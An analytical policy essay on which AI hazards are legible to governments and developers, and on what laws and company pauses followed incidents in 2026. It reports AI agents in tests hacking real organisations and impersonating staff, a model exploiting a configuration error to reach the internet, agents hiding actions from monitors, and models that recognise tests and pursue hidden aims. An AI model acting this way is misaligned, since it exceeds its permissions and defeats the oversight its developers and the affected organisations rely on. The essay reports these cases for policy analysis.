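Misalignment has a different problem, because its events may be too technical or too mild to make the news. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news-based databases favour novel or emotive stories with measurable harm, and so are likely to miss many cases of AI systems deceiving their users. The data also include little from tests before release, when developers would most like to find a hidden aim. Only 2% of the tracker's incidents happened before deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

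### Which scores would another rater change?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two people with backgrounds in AI research rated the same ten incidents, using the same reports and instructions. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under EU law, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ten incidents are too few for precise figures, but there is no reason to expect closer agreement on legibility.

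Changing one score by a point moves a hazard's mean by 0.25, enough to close the gap between any two neighbours from third to eighth place. The top of the ranking is more stable, since driverless cars would have to lose three points to tie with fraud. Ranking by minimum score is more sensitive to single changes, and a rater who gave biological weapons a 2 for measurability because a randomised trial now exists would move them from joint last to joint third.

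The most questionable score is the 4 for racing's visibility, because it is based on how visible the race is rather than how visible the skipped safety work that causes the harm is. A strict rater could give it a 2, which would lower racing's mean to 2.25, the same as for biological weapons.

The rating of 4 for attributing unauthorised agent actions is also open to challenge. In late October 2026, agents in a test run by the firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch could name the testing firm but did not name the models or their developers, because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

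Two scores would probably have been a point lower in January 2026. Fraud would have scored 2 for measurability, because the FBI had not yet published a separate count of AI-related complaints. Unauthorised agent actions would have scored 2 for visibility, because that summer's intrusions were not yet public. Other new evidence did not change any scores. The biology trial narrowed one of three unknowns, and the studies of junior hiring still differ on the cause.

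### The same hazards for a developer

All these scores are for a government. For a developer, visibility has to mean whether the company itself notices the harm. The developer scores below are equally a matter of judgement, and they cover the hazards where the comparison is most informative.

| Hazard | Government's mean | Developer's scores (visibility, attributability, measurability, warning time) | Developer's mean | Main reason |
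|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by an AI agent | 3.00 | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4.00 | The developer has the logs and knows how many runs there were |
| Deepfake fraud | 3.50 | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 3.00 | It may see the request for a fake voice but not the money lost |
| Job loss among young workers | 2.75 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.25 | It sees the tasks its model takes over but not the employers' payrolls |
| Deployed model with hidden aims | 1.75 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 1.75 | A model that recognises tests can mislead its developer too |

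Fraud is more legible than unauthorised agent actions to a government, but the order is reversed for a developer. Agent actions score below 5 for visibility because Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that when incident records stay inside a company, outsiders can't analyse the causes or hold the developer to account. Reporting laws require companies to disclose only some of this information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Mengesha and colleagues describe them, apply to a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires the reports to be public. A government with access to the logs could rate agent actions nearly as well as the developer does, but the logs would reveal much less about hidden aims.

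## Does legibility decide what gets governed first?

It seems natural to expect governments to deal first with the hazards they can see best. That expectation depends on four premises, one for each property:

1. Visible harm puts a problem on the political agenda.
2. Courts and regulators need someone to hold answerable.
3. Rule-makers need a quantity to set a limit on.
4. Institutions act only if the warning outlasts their response time.

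If a hazard must have all four properties before it is governed, its weakest property determines when that happens, so the minimum score predicts the order. Biological weapons, hidden aims and gradual disempowerment, which all have a minimum of 1, should then be governed last. If each property only makes action more likely, the mean score predicts the order better.

### Why some disasters change the law

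The usual account of how problems reach the agenda comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. In 1984 he described three mostly separate streams: problems competing for attention, solutions that somebody already favours, and politics, which includes the public mood and who is in power. When the streams meet, a window of opportunity opens for a new law. Kingdon thought that statistics about a problem often fail to get officials' attention without a push (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The push can come from a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event.

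Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines focusing events more narrowly. They are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal a danger, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description well, but gradual disempowerment meets almost none of these criteria.

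Such events have often changed the law. The US began requiring drugmakers to get approval before selling a new medicine after the drug sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits well-publicised incidents with several early shifts in AI policy, such as the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm that Britain used to select visa applicants.

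But many disasters don't lead to new policy. School shootings in the United States seldom do, despite the enormous attention they get. Governments also act without a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues estimate that, between 1995 and 2020, every eight or so extra human cases of bird flu in a quarter were associated with about a third more entries on emerging diseases in the Congressional Record. Bird flu never infected more than 120 people a year, yet policymakers reviewed how they manage health emergencies and who is liable for vaccines. Case counts drew policymakers' attention as a disaster usually does, so measurability can partly make up for a lack of visible harm.

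The attention an AI incident gets does not always match the harm it does. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of records from nine Mexican government agencies. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, calls this wildly under-reported. The Hugging Face attack did less obvious damage but alarmed politicians within weeks. On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Two members of Congress cited the attack when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*.

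The essay suggests that the difference was largely one of presentation, because the AI companies themselves stressed that the summer's incidents mattered. Other explanations are also plausible, and one comparison can't separate them. Research that DeLeo and colleagues review suggests that one event rarely opens a window for policy change and that several in succession are more likely to, and the Hugging Face attack came after several others. The attack also gave politicians a company to write to, whereas the obvious culprit in the Mexican case was a hacker.

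The first premise is therefore true only as a tendency. Birkland (2019) makes the same concession about his own theory in a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, where he says that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not guarantee any change.

### Someone to hold answerable

A civil court usually asks whether a harm would have happened anyway, and the person suing has to show that it probably would not have. This is difficult when AI only raises the odds. Suppose AI multiplied the number of successful biological attacks by 1.4, the factor that Hong and colleagues estimated for novices' laboratory tasks. For every 10 that would have succeeded without AI, 14 would succeed with it, so the probability that AI made the difference in any one of them is

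(1.4 − 1) / 1.4 ≈ 29%.

A victim who sued the developer with only this evidence would lose, because the factor would have to exceed 2 before the probability passed 50%. Records of the attacker's conversations, if they survived, could change the outcome in a particular case.

Even when the cause of a harm is clear, it can be hard to say who is responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Robodebt is a good example. AI products involve more contributors, since one company may train the model, another may build it into an application and a third may buy the application for its staff.

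Liability can improve a company's conduct before anyone sues, because insurers have a reason to demand precautions from the companies they cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that this pressure can only help with accidents. Nobody can buy insurance for an attack they intend to carry out, so the police still have to deal with misuse.

Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding in advance who is liable. Nuclear liability law generally makes a plant's operator pay for an accident, whoever was at fault. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars are looking to that law for ways to deal with large-scale harm from AI. Governments can therefore partly create attributability. But nuclear law relies on every plant having an operator, so the same approach would not work for the decline in junior hiring, which has no operator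 to hold liable.

The second premise applies much more to courts than to budgets, since a government can fund training without naming a culprit. Naming a culprit is not always enough either. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, describes an "enforcement gap", in which people can see a violation but nobody has the authority to punish it. One of its examples is AI reporting rules that give no one the power to order a pause.

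### A number to write into the rule

Some researchers want AI rules that work like speed limits, which rely on a number that both drivers and police can read. *The Nuclear Analogy* describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", borrowed from nuclear regulation, under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds. Someone would first have to measure those risks, and the ten hazards have their lowest average score on measurability.

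When Mengesha and colleagues asked potential users about their method for tracking AI incidents, those in government said that even a lower bound on how common incidents are would be widely useful.

However, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. It adds that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while policy was still open to change, though it doesn't attribute the same motives to AI companies. A company that holds the data can help keep a risk unmeasured, so a low measurability score may result from weak regulation as well as cause it.

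Regulators can also set a threshold for something easier to measure than the risk itself. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Regulators can apply this rule without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. The drawback, as Scott's foresters discovered, is that a simple measure can leave out something important. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold.

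The third premise is too strong, because governments can put pressure on a company without a number. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticizes the White House for intervening over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 without specific legal authority or a concrete threshold. Officials could still make their request, but other companies could not have known in advance whether their own models would be next. A government does need a number if it wants a rule that companies can plan around and courts can apply consistently.

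### Acting too late

The fourth premise amounts to saying that institutions act only when the margin, M = W − R, is positive. Taken literally, this is false, because governments often act too late. Birkland draws on similar work about the pace of politics, which is slow partly by design and can fall behind economic and social change.

The first COVID-19 spending bill was introduced in Congress on 4 March 2020 and became law on 6 March, two months after newspapers began reporting on the virus. Ten more laws followed by mid-August. According to DeLeo and colleagues, these laws paid for tests, treatment and economic relief, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. So institutions may still respond to the damage when the margin is negative.

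The premise is more plausible if it means only that institutions *prevent* a harm when they have time, but that version is nearly true by definition and doesn't help predict which harm they tackle first. A long warning can delay action because officials can wait another year, as they did with asbestos. Alarm also shortens R. Congress needed two days for the first COVID-19 bill, while SB 53 took almost a year to come into force. Warning time is probably a better guide to whether governments will succeed than to when they will start.

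### Would leaders stop for a problem they understood?

Even if the premises were stronger, they would describe only what helps a government act, and a government can understand a problem and still do nothing. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai predicts that leaders would probably hold back a system with an open problem they understood. One commenter called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it. Another expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system even if someone showed them that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

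The first commenter cited a Pentagon contract as evidence. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, on 14 July, xAI announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

This example is less damning than it first appears. AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same maximum value as xAI's. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to the Defense Department to question the award. According to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), an article on her office's website, her letter cited reports that xAI was a late addition that nobody had considered before March. The department may therefore have chosen xAI before the posts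 appeared. It may also have believed that xAI had fixed the fault, in which case the problem was no longer open in Dai's sense.

Still, the department could have waited but didn't. The episode is good evidence that a public scandal doesn't always stop a purchase, but weaker evidence that leaders would deploy a system they thought might kill thousands of people. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in 2026 is evidence against the second claim.

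The earlier example of two racing developers shows what would have to change. If a disaster costs each developer D, a developer that releases now gains 30 in market share and adds nine percentage points of risk, so its advantage over testing first is

30 − 0.09 × D.

When D, the loss from a disaster, is 100, the gain from releasing early is 21. Suppose a frightening incident convinces both developers that D is 200. They now understand the danger better, but they still gain 12 by releasing early. Both would prefer testing only if D rose above 333.

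*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result with a different model. A developer loses the same amount, D, from a disaster whether it wins or loses the race, so D cancels out of the choice between leading and following. A warning then changes little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability. It could speed up the race if each developer believed its own system was safer than its competitor's. A penalty works better than information in both models, but their results differ because in the first a developer that tests lowers the total risk, while in the second the disaster depends mainly on who gets there first.

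Some commenters thought leaders would deploy anyway. Dai replied that these commenters could replace "legible safety problems" in his argument with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", meaning those that would hold back a release. This protects his advice to researchers, but it makes the halt assumption true by definition. He guessed that the problem most likely to hold back a release at xAI was "wokeness". His example suggests that leaders stop for problems that matter to them, which legibility doesn't capture because they can understand a problem without caring about it.

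### Biological weapons without a case

A risk does not have to be legible to be governed early. No attack with AI-assisted biological weapons has been recorded, yet developers filter requests for help with such weapons, and SB 53 includes them among the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for.

One explanation is dread. In research he summarised in 1987, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how controllable and deadly they seemed. The qualities that went together most strongly formed a factor he called dread, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, as a deliberate plague would. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whether or not it killed many people in a normal year.

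Another explanation is that biological weapons were already illegal. An international convention has banned their development and stockpiling since the 1970s, and countries that joined it had to prohibit them at home. A legislator worried about AI could therefore propose restricting a new route to these weapons without having to persuade anyone that the weapons themselves were bad.

Security agencies may also help explain what gets governed first. When chatbots appeared, governments already employed people to prevent biological attacks, and these officials had budgets, laboratory contacts and a reason to raise the subject. They may also have secret evidence that would make the hazard more legible to them than the public record suggests. This explanation is hard to separate from the legal one, because governments gave agencies much of this work in order to enforce the law.

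If dread alone decided what gets governed, rules against a deployed model with hidden aims would be equally strong, since an AI takeover would be just as catastrophic and harder to control. SB 53 does cover loss of control, which supports the dread explanation. But no treaty bans hidden aims, and no long-established agency has the job of finding them. The history of encryption suggests that law and agencies can be enough to produce controls without dread. Until the 1990s the United States controlled exports of strong encryption software as munitions, although few people were afraid of it.

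Existing law therefore seems to best explain how easily governments extended their rules to AI, while dread probably better explains why they banned these weapons in the first place. This judgement rests on very few cases.

A weaker version of the legibility claim is also defensible. Perhaps a new hazard can be governed early if it closely resembles a legible one. AI-assisted biological attacks are illegible, but biological attacks in general are less so. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Natural epidemics show what a virus can do. *The California Report* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, whose destructive power people can predict reliably without watching one explode. Gradual disempowerment has no close legible parallel, since even the comparison with oil states is disputed.

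### How to tell the rival explanations apart

Legibility mostly belongs to the first of Kingdon's three streams, the problem itself. The other two, policy and politics, offer rival explanations for what gets governed first. A cheap remedy or a ready legal template makes a solution easier to adopt, while organised victims or opponents change the politics. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) likewise links success to the problem, policy and political context together. The table lists observations that would favour each rival explanation over legibility.

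| Rival predictor | Hazards that would come first | Observation that would favour it over legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the remedy | Those with a cheap remedy | A government acts when the remedy becomes cheaper, although the evidence of harm has not changed |
| Organised victims or opponents | Those whose victims can lobby and whose causes have few defenders | Of two equally legible harms, the one with a union or trade association behind it gets a law first |
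| Ready legal template | Those that resemble something already illegal | Two countries have the same evidence, and the one with a suitable statute acts first |
| Dread | Those that seem catastrophic and uncontrollable | Governments act on a dreaded hazard with no cases and no law to extend before they act on a common, mild one |

A commenter on Dai's post argued that cost, rather than legibility, decides which risks leaders act on. On this view, leaders already understand the problem of giving AI the right aims, but the obvious remedy, holding off on building the most advanced systems, is too expensive. If someone found a cheap remedy, leaders would "magically understand alignment overnight". The Broad Street pump can't show which explanation is right, because Snow's warning was clear and his remedy was cheap. A better test would be a hazard that was either clear or cheap to fix, but not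 both.

Organised interests can resist regulation or push for it. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state policy committees, found that industry voices carried disproportionate weight and that the committees largely left out the option of slowing or refusing AI. It also found that policy discussion began only after companies had deployed AI widely. Legibility would also explain that timing, since harm is easier to see after deployment, so the timing doesn't favour either explanation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, however, leaders of the aviation industry supported the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes needed federal safety standards to succeed commercially.

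Workers can organise as well. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and won limits on how studios use AI, even though they had little data on job losses. Economists have since studied young programmers' job prospects in detail, but those programmers have no comparable union. This suggests that organisation matters more than legibility, although the writers won their limits through a contract rather than a law.

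The case for legal templates is strongest where a government acts quickly with an existing tool. In June 2026, as Lawfare describes, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. But an existing tool may be a poor fit. Safety tests before release follow the logic of product law, and Helen Toner argues in Fortune (2026) that focusing on release dates leaves out the systems that AI companies already use internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI.

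Comparing which hazards are legible with which are regulated would also sometimes mistake effect for cause, because regulation makes hazards legible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for stronger requirements to share information. If a legislature adopted these requirements, unauthorised agent actions would become more visible and easier to count, and someone who rated them a year later might conclude that the government had acted because they were so legible. A fair test has to use scores from before the law. For NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order, that means rating the measurability of driverless-car crashes as it was in 2020, perhaps a 2 instead of a 4.

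## What governments and developers have acted on so far

By early December 2026, governments had written binding rules for several kinds of misuse, accident and misalignment, but hardly any for structural risks. Many of the best-known responses to that summer's incidents were promises, which a company can withdraw whenever it likes, rather than rules that a government can enforce with penalties.

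### Sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them

Legislators have written their most specific rules on AI misuse for fake sexual images of real people, a hazard that is not among the ten rated above. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of software for making these images to 2017. The US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

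The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an AI-made intimate image of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host their users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The FTC enforces the removal requirement.

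The removal duty suits cases where the culprit is hard to find, because the victim has to tell the platform where the image is, but not who made it or with what software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the criminal provisions refer to both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal provisions refer only to the first. A court could therefore conclude that platforms don't have to remove AI fakes, although the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate depiction, which suggests that they do.

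The European Union banned AI tools that make non-consensual intimate deepfakes. In late December 2025 xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature, and within days users were making sexualised pictures of real women and girls. Researchers at AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that the tool produced at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The EU was already amending its AI Act to make it simpler for companies. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the amendments, and EU countries then added the ban to their position at the last minute, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

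The EU ban covers systems meant for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers general tools that predictably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, so it could apply to a chatbot like Grok. However, it may not cover some of the images that led to it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, mentions Grok's fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits the ban on intimate images to realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and a bikini picture might show neither.

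Companies that break the ban can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The same day, a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators who enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline. The ban could hardly have closed many websites in one day, but the lack of regulators is a more lasting problem.

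Deepfake fraud has attracted less new law, partly because fraud was already a crime. In the first widely reported case, well before Arup's, thieves used a cloned voice to take €220,000 from a British energy firm, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Fraudsters won't add labels, but the marks are more promising because the toolmaker has to add them. They help only if the fraudster uses a tool whose maker obeys EU law.

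### A ban and a delay in the same law

The regulation that banned undressing tools also postponed the AI Act's main protections against accidents. These protections require providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. High-risk systems include AI used to decide who gets public benefits and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products.

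| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not set up their authorities in time. Neither problem stopped the EU from banning undressing tools, and it accepted some vagueness to do so. That ban also relies on a judgement about whether safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", and the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines when the ban took effect.

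Legibility could explain the difference, but the theory about organised victims and opponents fits about as well. Anyone on X could see what Grok was doing, the company responsible was obvious, and researchers had a count within days, whereas wrong benefit decisions score 2 for visibility. The victims also differed. Entrevue cites a study that linked fifty European parliamentarians to pornographic deepfakes, while few legislators depend on a benefits office. So did the opponents. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the amendments through Parliament, presented the delay as help for entrepreneurs and engineers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Undressing apps have few such defenders.

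Europeans have some protection in the meantime, because EU data-protection law has restricted purely automated decisions about people since 2018. But even the AI Act's delayed duties might not cover another scheme like Robodebt. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and averaging someone's annual income is such a rule.

Cars were easier to regulate because governments already had vehicle safety law and agencies to apply it. NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in June 2021, 39 months after the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Since September 2014, before anyone had died, California has required companies that test driverless cars on its roads to report collisions, but Arizona had no such rule when the crash happened.

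### Rules on losing control

The first binding rules on misalignment came before the first widely reported intrusion by AI agents. The AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. A code of practice sets out how to comply and names four risks that developers must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it complies with the duty.

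California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

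SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody and were taking a hacking test at the time, so OpenAI could argue that neither provision required it to report the attack.

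These laws avoid the measurement problem by regulating procedure. A developer must describe how it looks for dangerous behaviour and report certain failures, but it does not have to show that the chance of its model having a hidden aim is below some threshold, which nobody could do. The drawback is that two developers can both comply even if one's model is much more dangerous than the other's.

Federal legislators have proposed stronger rules, but none had become law by early December. Six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced the attack. The bill would require developers to report incidents and submit to outside audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena (2026),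 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces the bill to a draft that predates the announcement, published on 4 June. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the same day, would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could ask a federal judge to block a model if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon do over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A court could easily apply these thresholds after a disaster, but to block a model beforehand, the judge would have to decide how likely a disaster of that size was. Biological weapons and hidden aims scored 1 for measurability because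 that likelihood is so hard to estimate.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

Developers responded to the Hugging Face attack faster than any legislature did. The last column of the table shows who could stop a company from reversing its decision or ignoring the measure.

| Response | Date | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | OpenAI |
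| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | From 20 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | OpenAI |
| Six companies sign the White House Accord | 29 September | Nobody |
| FTC investigates AI developers | Confirmed 30 September | The FTC, under existing law |

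The August pause applied to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on the models OpenAI planned to release next. Other research continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

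If the new procedure works as intended, a response will take about an hour, compared with the 23 days OpenAI took after the 27 June alert. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, an expense that a competitor could choose to avoid.

The procedure helps only if the monitors see the activity. In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training again. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported that in a review earlier that year they had found a way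 for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Only a few such incidents were public by then. The company found the others by reviewing its records after the attack, so in this case the response made the hazard easier to measure.

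The pause did happen, and OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system it can't adequately safeguard, but OpenAI decides what counts as adequate and when to resume. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was also OpenAI's own. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within the limits people had set in internal tests.

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the pledge and, as Semafor and Transformer reported, said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Developer A in the earlier race example reasons the same way, because it gains nothing from being the only one to test. Six months later, after its models had broken into real organisations during tests, Anthropic paused some of its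 riskier training environments for several weeks. Companies therefore seem willing to pause part of their work briefly, but the old pledge could have required a longer pause while competitors were catching up.

Governments have mostly held hearings and opened investigations. A parliamentary hearing in Australia covered the Medicare intrusion. The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably did not prompt it.

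The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
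4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply. The accord does ask companies to stop their models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways, which is the behaviour that caused the trouble. Trump called the approach "self-policing", and it was still voluntary in December, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

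That could change in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting. But Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, and he can veto a bill. A federal task force that he announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due at about the start of February.

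### Structural risks

No binding rule in this record requires developers to race less. SB 53 could help because it applies the same duties to every large developer in California, but its penalties are tiny compared with what a developer can gain. In the race example, both developers would test their models only if releasing an untested one cost them more than 21% of the market's profit. If that profit were $10 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $2.1 billion, which is 2,100 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The law also doesn't require developers to test for any particular length of time.

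The strictest rules that affect the race are binding US controls on exports of advanced chips, which the government is tightening. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These controls are meant to keep America ahead. They may slow Chinese developers, but they give American ones no reason to take more care. A larger lead might make it easier for an American company to pause, but only if its American competitors paused too.

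The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. The agreement doesn't require either government to limit anything. The talks could lead to a later agreement, and they might reduce the kind of fear between nuclear powers that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

Competition law deals with concentrated power only when it is power over customers and rivals in a market. A company with little market power could still take over decisions from the people who work for it. Competition law may even get in the way of a remedy, because an agreement between rival developers to delay their releases could look like a cartel.

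Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would come closer to the problem by requiring disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. According to WLRN, the bill's summary defines this to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities and systems that could dominate humans. A ban would remove the incentive to race towards such systems in any country that enforced it. It would also partly address gradual disempowerment, which depends on AI that outperforms people almost everywhere.

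Labour law has a similar limitation. California bars employers from relying entirely on an AI system when deciding to fire someone. This protects workers from mistaken or unexplained dismissals, so it addresses accidents more than structural risk. It would do little about the 19% gap in young workers' employment, which arose mainly because firms hired fewer people.

Voters have acted decisively on one structural harm, the strain that data centres put on a region's electricity and water. In November they passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict these buildings, which house AI's computers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No single data centre causes the whole strain, but each has an address, an owner and a planning application. Structural harms can apparently reach the ballot when people can see their sources.

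### How long each rule took

The table below includes only EU-wide and US federal rules written with AI or automated systems in mind. US states and other countries sometimes acted earlier, as California did with driverless cars. "EU frontier duties" are the AI Act's duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

| Hazard | First widely reported harm | First binding rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
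| Sexual deepfakes | 2017 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 7–8 years |
| Deepfake fraud | August 2019 | EU labelling duty, August 2026 | 7 years |
| Driverless-car crash | March 2018 | NHTSA reporting order, June 2021 | 3 years 3 months |
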